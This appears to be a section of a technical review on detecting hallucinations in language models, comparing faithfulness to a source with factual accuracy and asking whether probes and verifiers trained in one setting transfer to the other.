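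A probe can often detect whether a model produced an answer from memory or took it from a passage. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained probes on examples where the model could produce a name from memory and the researchers had removed it from the passage, and on examples where the model could not produce the name from memory and had to take it from the passage. The best probe reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.96 out of 1. When the researchers paired questions that a model could answer from memory with irrelevant passages, a simpler probe still attributed 92% of the answers to memory, so it was not just detecting that a passage was present.

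But knowing where an answer came from is not enough to tell whether it is right. Error rates rose by up to about 70% when a model needed its memory but relied on an irrelevant passage, and by about 30% when it needed the passage but relied on memory. Many errors remained even when the model used the right source. For example, if a model takes opening hours from a restaurant's record but misreads them, the probe can correctly identify the record as the source, but the answer is still unfaithful.

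A signal that predicts false answers might even be stronger for faithful answers than for unfaithful ones. Gao and colleagues amplified the neurons that had predicted false answers to trivia questions, and the models generally became more likely to accept misleading information in a prompt. If a model repeats a false claim about Marie Curie because the prompt contains it, for example, its answer is false but faithful to the prompt. The experiment changed the neurons' activity instead of using them as a detector, so it does not show how well they would detect unfaithful answers.

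The idea that a model can make an error despite having the right information carries over better. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave models a list of eight nouns, each paired with an action word, followed by a block of random text and a question about one of the nouns. They drew new pairs for every trial, so the models could not answer from memory of their training data. When a model answered wrongly, a probe still recovered the right word from its hidden state about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for a random guess among the eight words. So in some of these failures, the model had taken in the right information from its prompt but did not use it.

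The researchers also turned this into a detector that raises its score when the probe and the model disagree. Its AUROC was 0.079 higher than that of the model's own confidence, but it was not clearly better than the entropy of the model's answer probabilities. The task is far simpler than reading a document, since every answer is a single token from a fixed list. When a later instruction changed a pair, the probe did little better than chance on the model's errors, so it is doubtful that the method would work on documents that contain corrections or updates.

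## How often an unsupported statement is also false

One detector could serve both standards if almost every unsupported statement were false and almost every supported one true. The important number is therefore the share of unsupported statements that are true, such as the one about the terrace at The Mill. Published estimates range from under 4% to around 70%, depending on who wrote the text and how the researchers labelled it.

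### Early summarization systems

The low estimates come from the 2020 study by Maynez and colleagues that defined intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. They used 500 BBC articles from XSum, a dataset that pairs each article with the one-sentence introduction a journalist wrote for it. Four systems each summarized every article in one sentence, and the journalists' introductions served as a fifth set of summaries. Three annotators compared each summary with its article and marked the words that the article did not support. A summary counted as unfaithful if it had at least one word that all three had marked.

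In a second round, annotators used Wikipedia and Google to judge whether the unfaithful summaries were true. The researchers left out the journalists' sentences, which they presumed to be true. The last column below is the second column divided by the first.

| Writer | Unfaithful | Unfaithful but true | Share of unfaithful summaries that were true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PTGEN | 75.3% | 2.6% | 3.5% |
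| TConvS2S | 78.5% | 5.4% | 6.9% |
| TranS2S | 79.3% | 4.6% | 5.8% |
| BERTS2S | 73.1% | 7.8% | 10.7% |
| Journalists | 76.9% | not tested | presumed close to 100% |

Of the four systems, only BERTS2S started from a pretrained model, BERT, which had already learned from a large amount of general text. TranS2S has a very similar design but started from random weights, and its unfaithful summaries were true about half as often. Maynez and colleagues think pretraining gave BERTS2S background knowledge that made more of its additions true.

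"On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization" concludes that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations (additions not supported by the source) were erroneous. The figure was about 94% for the four systems together, but slightly under 90% for BERTS2S. Of all BERTS2S summaries, 64.1% had additions and 6.6% had true ones, so the additions were true in about 10.3% of the summaries that had them.

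The journalists' row matters more than the differences between systems. Journalists added content the article didn't support about as often as the systems did, but their additions were presumably almost all correct. The same annotators, working on the same articles, would therefore have found that unsupported content was nearly always false when it came from PTGEN and nearly always true when it came from journalists. A detector that flags unsupported content would be good at detecting PTGEN's falsehoods but useless for the journalists.

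The method also somewhat overstated how often the machines' additions were false. A summary counted as true only if all three annotators agreed, and a sentence with one correct addition and one mistake counted as false.

Maynez and colleagues also tested a support verifier, an entailment model that scored each summary against its article. Its scores correlated at 0.43 with the faithfulness labels but only 0.26 with the truth labels. When the researchers used it to pick the best of the four systems' summaries for each article, 31.5% of the chosen summaries were faithful and 38.6% were true, compared with 26.9% and 34.7% for BERTS2S alone. Because the systems made so many errors, choosing the better-supported summary usually meant choosing the more accurate one.

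### When half the additions are true

A year later, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) found very different proportions in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*. They studied 800 XSum summaries by BART, a stronger pretrained model, and labelled each entity, such as a name, place, date or number, instead of each summary. In one example, the article refers only to "Mr Juncker", and BART calls him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. The article doesn't support the title or the first name, but both are correct.

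Of the 2,838 entities, 1,921 were supported by the article, 441 were unsupported but true, and 421 were unsupported and false. The other 55 misused something from the article, and the researchers set them aside. So 51% of the unsupported entities were true. The real figure may be a little higher, because the annotators counted an entity as false if they found nothing online to confirm or refute it.

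Part of the gap between this result and the earlier one comes from the unit of measurement. If a sentence has two additions and each has an independent 50% chance of being true, the whole sentence is true 25% of the time. That is still well above 10.7%, so BART's additions were probably also more accurate than BERTS2S's.

Cao and colleagues then built separate classifiers for the two standards. Both used the same three features:

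1. The *prior probability* of an entity is the probability that a language model gives it after reading the rest of the summary but not the article.
2. The *posterior probability* is the same thing for a model that has also read the article.
3. The third feature records whether the entity appears in the article.

If the article provides evidence for an entity, its posterior probability should be well above its prior. An entity that is absent from the article but has a high prior may be background knowledge, such as Juncker's first name.

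The third feature, which checks the article, distinguished supported entities from unsupported ones with 92.9% accuracy on its own, and the full classifier reached 93.1%. For distinguishing true entities from false ones, the third feature alone reached only 81.3%, while the full classifier reached 91.0%. The two tasks could share their inputs, but judging whether an entity was true required more than checking the article.

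These counts also show a weakness of AUROC. Suppose a perfect support check flags all 862 added entities and nothing else, and every supported entity is true. As a detector of false entities, it would have a high AUROC of 0.91, but 51% of the entities it flagged would be true. The AUROC is high because the check correctly passes the 1,921 supported entities, which far outnumber the additions.

### Sentences that need outside knowledge

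The best evidence for newer models comes from Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*. They labeled 2,044 sentences from summaries of passages in FaithBench, an older benchmark. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B wrote some of the summaries for the study, and the rest were summaries by other models that were already in FaithBench.

Whether annotators label a statement as supported can depend on their background knowledge. For example, one passage says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963 and had six of them by 1986. A summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. Readers will think the passage supports this only if they know that the winner of the Masters gets a green jacket. Most benchmarks don't tell annotators how much of this knowledge they may use.

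Ding and colleagues gave such sentences a separate label, *out-dependent*. The document does not imply these sentences on its own, but it does when combined with outside knowledge. Annotators had to cite a reliable web page for each one.

| Label | Meaning | Share of sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explicitly supported | The document states it | 63% |
| Implicitly supported | It follows from the document | 13% |
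| Out-dependent | It follows only with outside knowledge | 8% |
| Fabricated | Neither the document nor outside knowledge supports it | 11% |
| Contradicting | It conflicts with the document | about 3% |

Fewer than 1% of the sentences were ambiguous in their wording, and a few stated no facts.

If annotators may use only the source, out-dependent sentences count as unfaithful. In that case, 22% of sentences are unfaithful, and a little over a third of those are true. If annotators may also use outside knowledge, out-dependent sentences count as faithful. The unfaithful share then falls to 14%, and almost none of those sentences are true, because the definition of "fabricated" excludes anything that outside knowledge supports. For the same summaries, the measured share of unfaithful sentences that are false can therefore be 64% or nearly 100%, depending only on the annotators' instructions.

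This also makes agreement between annotators a poor guide to whether their labels are right. One FaithBench passage mentions the 46th year of the Booker Prize, and a summary calls it the 2014 prize. The original annotators all accepted this, although the passage doesn't give the year. Another summary says a factory's last explosion was in July 2013. The passage mentions an explosion on that date but doesn't say whether it was the most recent, and two of the three annotators marked the sentence as questionable. Ding and colleagues labelled both sentences out-dependent. Maynez and colleagues had also found that people agree less about support than about truth. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their annotators scored 0.67 to 0.73 for support and 0.88 to 0.91 for truth.

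The mix of true and false unsupported sentences varies a great deal by model. Of the sentences written by Qwen3-8B, a small model, 29% were unfaithful, not counting the out-dependent ones. For GPT-5, the figure was only about 6%, but another 15% of its sentences were out-dependent or ambiguous. If nearly all of that 15% were out-dependent, as in the dataset as a whole, around 70% of GPT-5's unsupported sentences were true. A perfect support check on its summaries would then flag more than two true sentences for every false one. The estimate is rough, because the dataset has only 412 summaries across all models, and GPT-5 dates from 2025. But it fits the earlier results, in which models with more background knowledge also made more true additions.

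Ding and colleagues tested detectors on the same sentences. The prompted judges, including GPT-5, mostly labelled out-dependent sentences as faithful. Giving GPT-5 the web pages that the annotators had collected made its out-dependent labels correct more often, but it still missed as many out-dependent sentences.

The clearer cases were also difficult. With the out-dependent and ambiguous sentences removed, GPT-5 with the web pages had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful sentences) of 81.4%. A 7-billion-parameter version of *MiniCheck* had 61.8%, and *ReDeEP* had 57.6%, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-5's score may be slightly too high, because the researchers used it and four other models to find possible mistakes in the labels.

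### Judges that accept what they already know

Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) examined why prompted judges fail to flag true additions in *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*. They inserted short descriptions after names in correct news summaries. After "Belfast", for example, they inserted either "a city of the United Kingdom", which is true but not in the article, or "a city in America", which is false. This gave them 501 summaries with a true addition, 410 with a false one and 425 with none.

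The judge had to say whether each summary was faithful to the article and, separately, whether it was factually correct. It got credit only if both answers were right. The table shows how often GPT-4o got both right under three methods. In the last method, the judge split the summary into claims and received evidence for each one from both the article and a collection of background facts.

| Summary | Direct verdict | Step-by-step reasoning | With retrieved evidence |
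| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True addition | 41% | 22% | 48% |
| False addition | 95% | 94% | 83% |
| No addition | 51% | 73% | 48% |

GPT-4o detected nearly all the false additions but fewer than half of the true ones, and it detected even fewer of the true ones when asked to reason first. In one case, the summary described Scotland as a "home nation of the United Kingdom", which the article did not mention. GPT-4o's reasoning described the phrase as factual but irrelevant, and its final answer was that the summary was faithful.

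Qi and colleagues read 30 of the errors that GPT-4o made on true additions when it reasoned step by step. In 19, it treated the addition as faithful, either because it relied on its own knowledge or because it assumed the article supported the addition. In nine, it judged the addition false for lack of evidence. In the other two, its final verdict did not match its reasoning.

A larger model doesn't necessarily help. With the direct method, the Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters correctly classified 41% of true additions, compared with 19% for the 32-billion model and 18% for the 72-billion model. Larger models have probably learned more of the inserted facts in training, which creates more opportunities for them to label a fact as supported when it isn't in the article.

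Retrieved evidence raised GPT-4o's score on true additions but led to more errors on the other summaries. Wikidata covered only 36% of the names, so the background facts also came from GPT-4o, and the method partly gave the model's own knowledge back to it. But on the summaries that Maynez's annotators had labelled, which contain few true additions, GPT-4o got half of the true additions right with a direct verdict and none with retrieved evidence.

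The inserted phrases are artificial, and some of the false ones are absurd, so the 95% figure is probably too high for ordinary mistakes. All these judges also date from 2024. But the bias matters when testing detectors, because a judge that mostly flags false additions will look like a good detector of unfaithfulness on a dataset where most additions are false. In the version of Maynez's dataset that Qi and colleagues used, 92% of the summaries had false content. The same judge would miss many unsupported sentences from a model like GPT-5, whose additions are more often true.

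### Faithful answers that are false

All four studies assume that the source is right, so their figures don't count supported statements that are false, such as the one about reservations at The Mill. Maynez and colleagues, for instance, counted every faithful summary as true, and Ding and colleagues assumed that no document conflicted with outside knowledge.

Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025) deliberately created such cases in *FaithEval*. They took about 1,000 multiple-choice science questions from school tests and had a language model write several paragraphs of fabricated evidence for a wrong answer to each. For a question about why a tree branch floats on water, the fabricated text says that wood is magnetic. They told the models being tested to use only the text provided, so the faithful answer is "wood is magnetic", although the true answer is "wood is buoyant".

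Without any text, GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly. With the fabricated text, it gave the faithful answer only 47.5% of the time, although people found that answer in 95% of the cases they tried. Nearly half of GPT-4o's answers were therefore faithful to the text but false. If all its other answers were true ones recalled from memory, a perfect support verifier would approve every false answer and flag every true one, so the verifier's AUROC for detecting false answers would be 0, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

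*FaithEval* has two other parts. In one, with 2,400 cases, the researchers removed the answer from the text and told the models to reply "unknown". For example, one text gives the shares of Dallas commuters who carpooled and who used public transport in 2015, but the question asks about 2009. The models' accuracy was 14 to 68 percentage points lower than on the original texts. Phi-3-medium, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, fell from 75.8% to 7.4%. A model that replies from memory gives an unsupported answer that may well be true, but the scoring counts it as an error even if it is.

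In the remaining 1,500 cases, two documents support different answers. In one case, the first document says that the tiger in *Life of Pi* is named Richard Parker, and the second says William Shakespeare. A verifier that accepts a claim when any document supports it, as *MiniCheck* does, would approve both answers. The models were supposed to report the conflict. On average, the GPT-4 models did so 89% of the time and the Phi-3 models 6%. But when Ming and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look for conflicts in ordinary texts that had none, its accuracy fell from 90% to 85%.

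The 18 models in these tests were all released by September 2024. More importantly, the researchers chose how many texts would be false, so the results show how far the two standards can diverge when a source is wrong, but not how often they diverge in normal use. This might happen regularly in a system that searches the open web but almost never in one that searches carefully edited documents.

### Whether the same models do well on both tests

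Model rankings are a less direct way to compare faithfulness and factual accuracy. If both depend on the same abilities, the models that are most accurate from memory should also write the most faithful summaries.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests how well models recall facts in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and its rankings depend on the measure. In autumn 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. This rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals, so it measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, which rewards correct answers and penalizes wrong ones, at 54.

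Claude Fable 5.1's net score was 46. If that is its percentage of correct answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, it got about 22% of the questions wrong, for a hallucination rate of roughly 69%. So the most accurate model was far from the most cautious. A ranking of summarizers could agree with one of these closed-book rankings but not the other.

The company Vectara ranks models by how faithfully they summarize a private set of articles. It introduced its current test with models such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, which are at least a generation older than the leaders on AA-Omniscience, so the two lists can't be used to calculate a rank correlation for current models.

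Google's *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) is more useful here because it tests the same models in both settings. Gemini 3 Pro, the top model overall, scored 69.0% on answering from a long document. On questions answered from memory, it scored 76.4% and GPT-5 scored 55.8%, according to The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth*. When the models could search the web, they scored 83.8% and 77.7%, so the gap shrank from 21 points to 6. This suggests that access to sources can make up for much of the knowledge a model lacks, though two models are far too few to establish how rankings compare.

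We would learn little about detectors even from a complete set of rankings. Close agreement between the rankings could mean only that stronger models do better at most things. It would not show that the same statements are both unfaithful and false, because one test scores summaries and the other scores answers to unrelated questions. Weak agreement would be more informative. It would suggest that the mix of unfaithful and false statements differs from model to model, and that a detector tuned on one model's errors might do badly on another's. But it could also result from differences in the tests' automatic judges or rules about refusals, or from scores too close together to rank reliably.

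## Whether a monitor trained in one setting works in the other

Trying a monitor trained in one setting on the other is a more direct test than comparing rankings of models. Probes often do badly on a new task even when both tasks come with a source, so a probe trained on unfaithful summaries might do badly on answers from memory just because the task changed. A drop in its performance would suggest that the two failures need different detectors only if it were larger than the drop from changing tasks within one setting.

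To measure either loss, we have to keep the test set fixed. Let *A*(*s* → *t*) be the AUROC of a monitor trained on task *s* and tested on task *t*. Then

loss(*s* → *t*) = *A*(*t* → *t*) − *A*(*s* → *t*)

Suppose a probe trained on news summaries has an AUROC of 0.70 on answers from memory, and a probe trained on such answers has 0.85. The loss is 0.15. If the summary probe also loses 0.15 on restaurant descriptions, which do have a source, there is no sign that the lack of a source added to the loss. Comparing the 0.70 with the same probe's score on summaries would be misleading, because one task may be harder than the other.

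A probe must also be used on the activations of the model it was trained on. In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on one model's hidden states and tested them on another's, for five pairs of models. The AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.52, which is no better than guessing. Obeso and colleagues' probes did well on text written by other models, but they still read the activations of the model they were trained on.

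### Losses between tasks that both have a source

*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* trained probes on Llama 2 13B for three tasks: summarizing news, replying in a conversation using a supplied fact, and describing restaurants from E2E records. It then tested each probe on the other two tasks. The table gives the F1 scores and the score from flagging answers at random at the best possible rate.

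| Test task | Trained on the same task | Trained on another task | Random flagging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News summaries | 0.70 | 0.67 (conversation), 0.65 (restaurants) | 0.43 |
| Conversation | 0.93 | 0.84 (summaries), 0.81 (restaurants) | 0.79 |
| Restaurants | 0.86 | 0.71 (conversation), 0.06 (summaries) | 0.71 |

The researchers describe this as a lack of generalization, which seems too strong for the summaries. On summaries, probes trained on the other two tasks kept most of their advantage over random flagging. Probes likewise transferred to conversations kept a little of it, and those transferred to restaurants kept none.

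The F1 score of 0.06 is hard to interpret. More than half of the restaurant descriptions had errors, so a score that low probably means the probe flagged hardly any of them. It had been trained on summaries, only 28% of which had errors. It may still have given the faulty descriptions higher scores than the good ones, with nearly all of the scores below the cut-off. F1 would be low both in that case and if the probe had failed completely, and the study does not give AUROCs, which could separate the two.

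The researchers offer two explanations for the losses. The probes may have learned quirks of each dataset, in which case training on many more tasks might help. Or there may be no consistent signal of hallucination to learn.

Changing the kind of error can reduce a monitor's performance as much as changing the task. A probe trained on Llama's own errors in news summaries had an F1 of 0.75 on other errors of that kind, but only 0.17 on errors that people had introduced by editing correct summaries. Both tests used news summaries with a source, so neither the task nor the setting explains the difference.

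### How a detector can score well by recognizing the task

Some monitors that score well on RAGTruth may owe much of that score to a shortcut. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) recalculated results separately for each RAGTruth task for *ReDeEP*, the detector that compares a model's use of context and memory. These are the figures for Llama 2 7B, with the number of faulty answers inferred from the published precision and recall.

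| Task | Faulty answers | *ReDeEP*'s AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data-to-text | 123 of 150 | 0.40 |
| Question answering | 52 of 150 | 0.64 |
| Summarization | 51 of 150 | 0.58 |
| All three together | 226 of 450 | 0.73 |

The detector's combined score is higher than its score on any single task, even though it did worse than guessing on data-to-text. This is because AUROC compares every faulty answer with every good one, which gives 226 × 224 = 50,624 pairs, and only 27% of them compare two answers to the same task. In another 48%, the faulty answer is a data-to-text description and the good answer comes from a different task. A detector that scores all data-to-text descriptions higher than other answers will get all of these pairs right without checking anything against a source.

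Dubanowska and colleagues tested this with a rule that flags every data-to-text answer and nothing else. It catches 123 of the 226 faulty answers (54.4%) and wrongly flags 27 of the 224 good ones (12.1%). For a rule with only two possible outputs,

AUROC = (1 + share of faulty answers flagged − share of good answers flagged) / 2

which comes to (1 + 0.544 − 0.121) / 2 = 0.71. That is slightly better than SAPLMA's 0.70 and not far below *ReDeEP*'s 0.73. For Llama 2 13B, the rule scored 0.81 and *ReDeEP* 0.82.

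A probe could easily learn this rule. The data-to-text prompts contain a record in JSON, a standard format for structured data, and a simple classifier on Llama 2 7B's activations identified those prompts perfectly. The combined scores of *ReDeEP* and SAPLMA are therefore poor evidence that they can detect unfaithfulness. The classifier's result doesn't prove that either method relied on the rule, though, and *ReDeEP*'s 0.64 on questions is better than chance.

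The shortcut doesn't help on a dataset with only one task, so Dubanowska and colleagues also used SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. A linear probe trained on RAGTruth had an AUROC of 0.51 on SQuAD, compared with 0.69 for one trained on SQuAD itself. A probe trained on SQuAD also scored 0.51 on RAGTruth's questions, although both tasks involve answering from short passages.

Differences in labeling may explain part of this. RAGTruth's annotators marked any unsupported words, while in the SQuAD test a language model judged whether each answer matched a reference answer. A response with the right answer and one invented detail could be labeled unfaithful in RAGTruth and correct in the SQuAD test.

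Linear probes moved between RAGTruth's own tasks also had AUROCs near chance, from 0.45 to 0.56. But the probes in that experiment reached only 0.56 to 0.60 even on the task they were trained on, so these results are more evidence of weak probes than of poor transfer.

### Probes that transfer better

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) got much better results on RAGTruth in *Grounding Probes*. Their method uses one model, which they call the observer, to read another model's answer.

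1. The observer reads the passages, the question and the finished answer, without generating anything.
2. The method takes the observer's hidden states from a layer near the middle and averages them over all the tokens of the answer.
3. It compresses the result to 512 numbers.
4. A linear classifier turns these into a probability that the answer contains something unsupported.

The classifier was trained on RAGTruth's 15,090 training responses, using each of four observer models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. It was then tested on RAGTruth and, without retraining, on HaluEval, another dataset of labelled answers. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the four observers.

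| Task | RAGTruth | HaluEval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question answering | 0.858–0.870 | 0.837–0.943 |
| Data-to-text | 0.861–0.880 | not included |
| Summarization | 0.770–0.838 | 0.643–0.704 |
| Conversation | not included | 0.682–0.804 |
| All together | 0.879–0.894 | not given |

The task shortcut explains little of this. The largest observer averaged 0.859 over the three RAGTruth tasks, compared with 0.894 for all the answers together.

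The HaluEval results are good evidence that a probe can work on questions from a new dataset. However, differences in style may have helped, because HaluEval's creators had ChatGPT write the wrong answers and took the right ones from existing datasets. The weaker result on conversations is unsurprising, since RAGTruth has no conversations. It is more puzzling that the probes did 0.10 to 0.17 worse on HaluEval's summaries, since RAGTruth does include summaries. We can't calculate the loss as defined above, because Rathmayr and colleagues did not train a probe on HaluEval for comparison.

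Several differences might explain why these probes did so much better than Dubanowska and colleagues' linear ones:

- **What the probe reads.** Averaging over the whole answer beat reading the second-last token by 0.10 to 0.12 in Rathmayr and colleagues' own comparison. Dubanowska and colleagues read only the last token.
- **The amount of training data.** The observer probes learned from the responses of all six RAGTruth models. The earlier probes apparently learned from one model's responses at a time, or about a sixth as many.
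- **Protection against memorizing.** Without compression, the largest observer's probe ranked its training answers almost perfectly but scored only 0.80 on the test set. Compression raised that to 0.89, and stronger regularization (a penalty on large weights) worked about as well.
- **The reading model.** Using a separate observer makes it possible to train one probe on many models' answers. Rathmayr and colleagues did not test a probe on the writing model's own activations, so we don't know whether the observer is otherwise an advantage.

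All of these comparisons used RAGTruth for both training and testing, so they show what makes a probe better on familiar data but not whether the same choices help it transfer.

*A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) also used an observer, and its linear probe lost very little accuracy when moved between two sets of news summaries, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. Within each set the probe was nearly perfect, with F1 scores of 0.99 and 0.97. The score for a simple measure of how many words a summary shares with its article fell from 0.78 to 0.42 when the measure was moved from CNN/Daily Mail to XSum.

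This was an easy test of transfer, because both sets consist of news articles and GPT-4.1-mini wrote all the faulty sentences after being told to make up a detail that was not in the article. The probe may have learned how GPT-4.1-mini writes such sentences, as O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge.

Two of their other findings make it doubtful that the probe would work without a source. When they ran it on a million passages of unrelated text, repetitive passages consistently got the lowest scores, meaning the probe rated them least like hallucination. They also altered a model's activations along the probe's direction while it wrote summaries. Pushing away from hallucination made 84% of the summaries repetitive, and pushing towards it reduced that share to less than 5%. The probe may therefore partly measure whether a sentence repeats earlier text. That is useful when the earlier text is a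 source, but a model answering from memory has no source text to repeat, even when its answer is true.

### Error rates and thresholds

A monitor can appear to fail in a new setting just because errors are rarer there. If it flags 80% of bad answers and 15% of good ones in both settings, a larger share of its flags will be false alarms in the setting with fewer errors.

| | Half of the answers are bad | One in ten is bad |
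| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad answers flagged | 400 of 500 | 80 of 100 |
| Good answers flagged | 75 of 500 | 135 of 900 |
| Share of flagged answers that are bad | 84% | 37% |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.51 |

The monitor has the same AUROC in both columns, so it tells bad answers from good ones equally well. But most of its alarms in the second column are false.

Rathmayr and colleagues' probe had this problem. With the 14-billion-parameter observer and a threshold of 0.5, its F1 was 0.76 on all of RAGTruth's test answers, 35% of which were faulty, but 0.40 on the answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, about 10% of which were faulty. The probe was also somewhat worse at ranking the GPT answers, with AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.81, compared with 0.84 to 0.92 on answers from the other four models. But the smaller share of faulty answers probably accounts for most of the fall in F1.

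If a monitor's scores are accurate probabilities in the old setting, it is possible to correct them for a new error rate:

new odds = old odds × (odds of an error in the new setting / odds of an error in the old setting)

When the error rate falls from 35% to 10%, the multiplier is (0.10/0.90) / (0.35/0.65), or about 0.21. An old score of 0.5 then means only a 17% chance of an error, and the threshold has to rise from 0.5 to about 0.83 to keep the same meaning. The correction assumes that good and bad answers each get the same spread of scores as before. If the new errors differ in ways that affect the monitor's scores, changing the threshold will not fix that.

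Models usually make more mistakes when answering from memory than when given a good passage. If a study tests a monitor across these two settings and reports only F1 or accuracy at a fixed threshold, readers could mistake the change in the models' error rate for a difference between unfaithfulness and falsehood.

### Monitors that cross from one setting to the other

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to test directly whether a monitor trained in one setting works in the other. Its detector looks for answers that depend on a misleading phrase in the prompt. In one example, a model choosing between the physicists Peter Higgs and Stephen Hawking wrongly prefers Higgs because the question mentions an honorary doctorate. Without that phrase, it prefers Hawking. In a similar example where the model was right, removing the most influential phrase left the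 two candidates nearly tied.

The detector suppresses each short phrase in turn and measures how much the model's preference shifts. It then deletes the most influential phrase and repeats the process once on what is left. A linear classifier uses these shifts, together with some of the model's hidden states, to predict whether the original answer was correct.

The researchers trained a detector on TriviaQA and tested it on DROP, whose questions require reading a passage and often some arithmetic. The AUROC was 0.85 for Mistral and 0.71 for both Llama and Qwen. Detectors trained on DROP reached 0.97 for Mistral, 0.92 for Llama and 0.91 for Qwen, so training on TriviaQA instead lowered the AUROC by 0.12, 0.21 and 0.20.

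In Tong and colleagues' experiment, the move from TriviaQA to DROP was probably another move between two grounded tasks, even though TriviaQA is often used as a closed-book test, with no source. To find out what caused each error, they asked the TriviaQA questions again "without the retrieved context", which implies that the original prompts had included it. The answer format also changed, since the models chose between two given answers on TriviaQA and wrote their own on DROP.

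The researchers in the same study also tested transfer within the closed-book setting. They trained classifiers on models' answers to questions about scientists, given without the scientists' full profiles, and tested them on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. For Qwen, how well a classifier transferred depended on what it measured. One that used only ordinary hidden states fell from 0.76 on scientists to 0.63 on the new subjects, while one that also used the changes in hidden states caused by suppressing phrases fell only from 0.85 to 0.83.

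Rathmayr and colleagues tested transfer between the two settings in their supporting experiments. They trained observer probes on answers to questions given without a passage, labelled by how well each answer's words matched a reference answer. They used 428,619 answers to train three of the probes and 100,000 to train one. On RAGTruth, these probes had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.72, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 for the probes trained on RAGTruth itself.

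Part of that gap comes from the compression step, which the probes trained without passages also lacked. Compared with uncompressed probes trained on RAGTruth, they lost 0.08 to 0.21. Even in that comparison, the probes read different layers and the observers ran at different numerical precision.

The closed-book probes' AUROC of 0.64 to 0.72 is also close to what simple baselines achieve. On the same 2,700 test answers, flagging every data-to-text description would give an AUROC of about 0.72, based on the published error rates, and answer length alone gives 0.66. Without separate scores for each task, we can't tell whether the probes had learned anything about faithfulness.

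LEMON, the detector based on attention patterns, was tested in the opposite direction. It was trained on RAGTruth and tested on answers from memory. How much performance it lost in the transfer is unknown, because there was no version trained on answers from memory for comparison.

The table compares these results. The fifth column gives the score of a monitor of the same kind trained on the test task.

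| Monitor | Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Trained on the test task | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe, Dubanowska and colleagues | RAGTruth, with source | SQuAD, with source | 0.514 | 0.686 | 0.17 |
| Phrase removal, Tong and colleagues | TriviaQA, probably with source | DROP, with source | 0.705–0.852 | 0.907–0.968 | 0.12–0.21 |
| Observer probe, Rathmayr and colleagues | Questions without source | RAGTruth, with source | 0.642–0.723 | 0.786–0.851 | 0.08–0.21 |
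| LEMON | RAGTruth, with source | Answers from memory | 0.68 | not tested | unknown |

Monitors lose about as much when moved between settings (0.08 to 0.21) as when moved between grounded tasks (0.12 to 0.21). A change of subject can cause a similar loss in mostly closed-book tasks, where Vaddi and Vaddi's neuron classifiers lost 0.22 on average. So these results don't suggest that moving between tasks with and without a source is harder than any other change of task. But they can't rule it out, because each row has its own models, probes and labels, and an extra loss of 0.05 or even 0.10 could easily go unnoticed.

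Support verifiers depend on whether the text they receive contains the answer. In Tong and colleagues' tests, *MiniCheck* reached an AUROC of 0.99 on the questions about scientists when it could compare how well the full profiles supported the model's answer and the alternative. The same method scored 0.51 on GSM8K, school mathematics problems for which no document states the answer.

However, *MiniCheck* can do poorly even when it has a source. This version scored only 0.53 on DROP, which supplies a passage, perhaps because the answers often have to be worked out from several numbers. When Rathmayr and colleagues ran a version of *MiniCheck* on RAGTruth, its AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.61 on each task. It was designed to check single claims, and whole responses may be too long for it.

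### A four-way test

A better experiment would vary only whether the model is given a source. It would use two sets of questions on different subjects, each question paired with a passage that contains the answer. The same model would answer every question with and without its passage. Researchers would train one probe on the first set with passages and another on the first set without them, then test both probes on both versions of the second set.

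| | Tested on set 2 with passages | Tested on set 2 without passages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Trained on set 1 with passages** | *a* | *b* |
| **Trained on set 1 without passages** | *c* | *d* |

The subject changes in all four cells, so its effect largely cancels out. The extra drop in performance from using a monitor in the setting it wasn't trained in is *a* − *c* on answers with passages and *d* − *b* on answers without them.

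Suppose that a probe trained on other questions from set 2 with passages reaches 0.90, while *a* is 0.72 and *c* is 0.71. Changing the subject then lowers the score by 0.18, and crossing between settings lowers it by only another 0.01. For answers with passages, a probe trained with passages would be hardly any better than one trained without them. If *c* were 0.55, the case for separate probes would be much stronger. Results could also differ between the two directions, because a probe trained with passages may learn to compare the answer with the passage, which it can't do when there isn't one.

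The training sets would need the same number of answers and the same share of bad ones. No person or document should appear in both training and test data. Tong and colleagues found that one hidden-state probe's AUROC rose by 0.14 to 0.22 when questions about the same person appeared in both. The experiment would also need several pairs of question sets, because a monitor might transfer unusually well or badly between any one pair.

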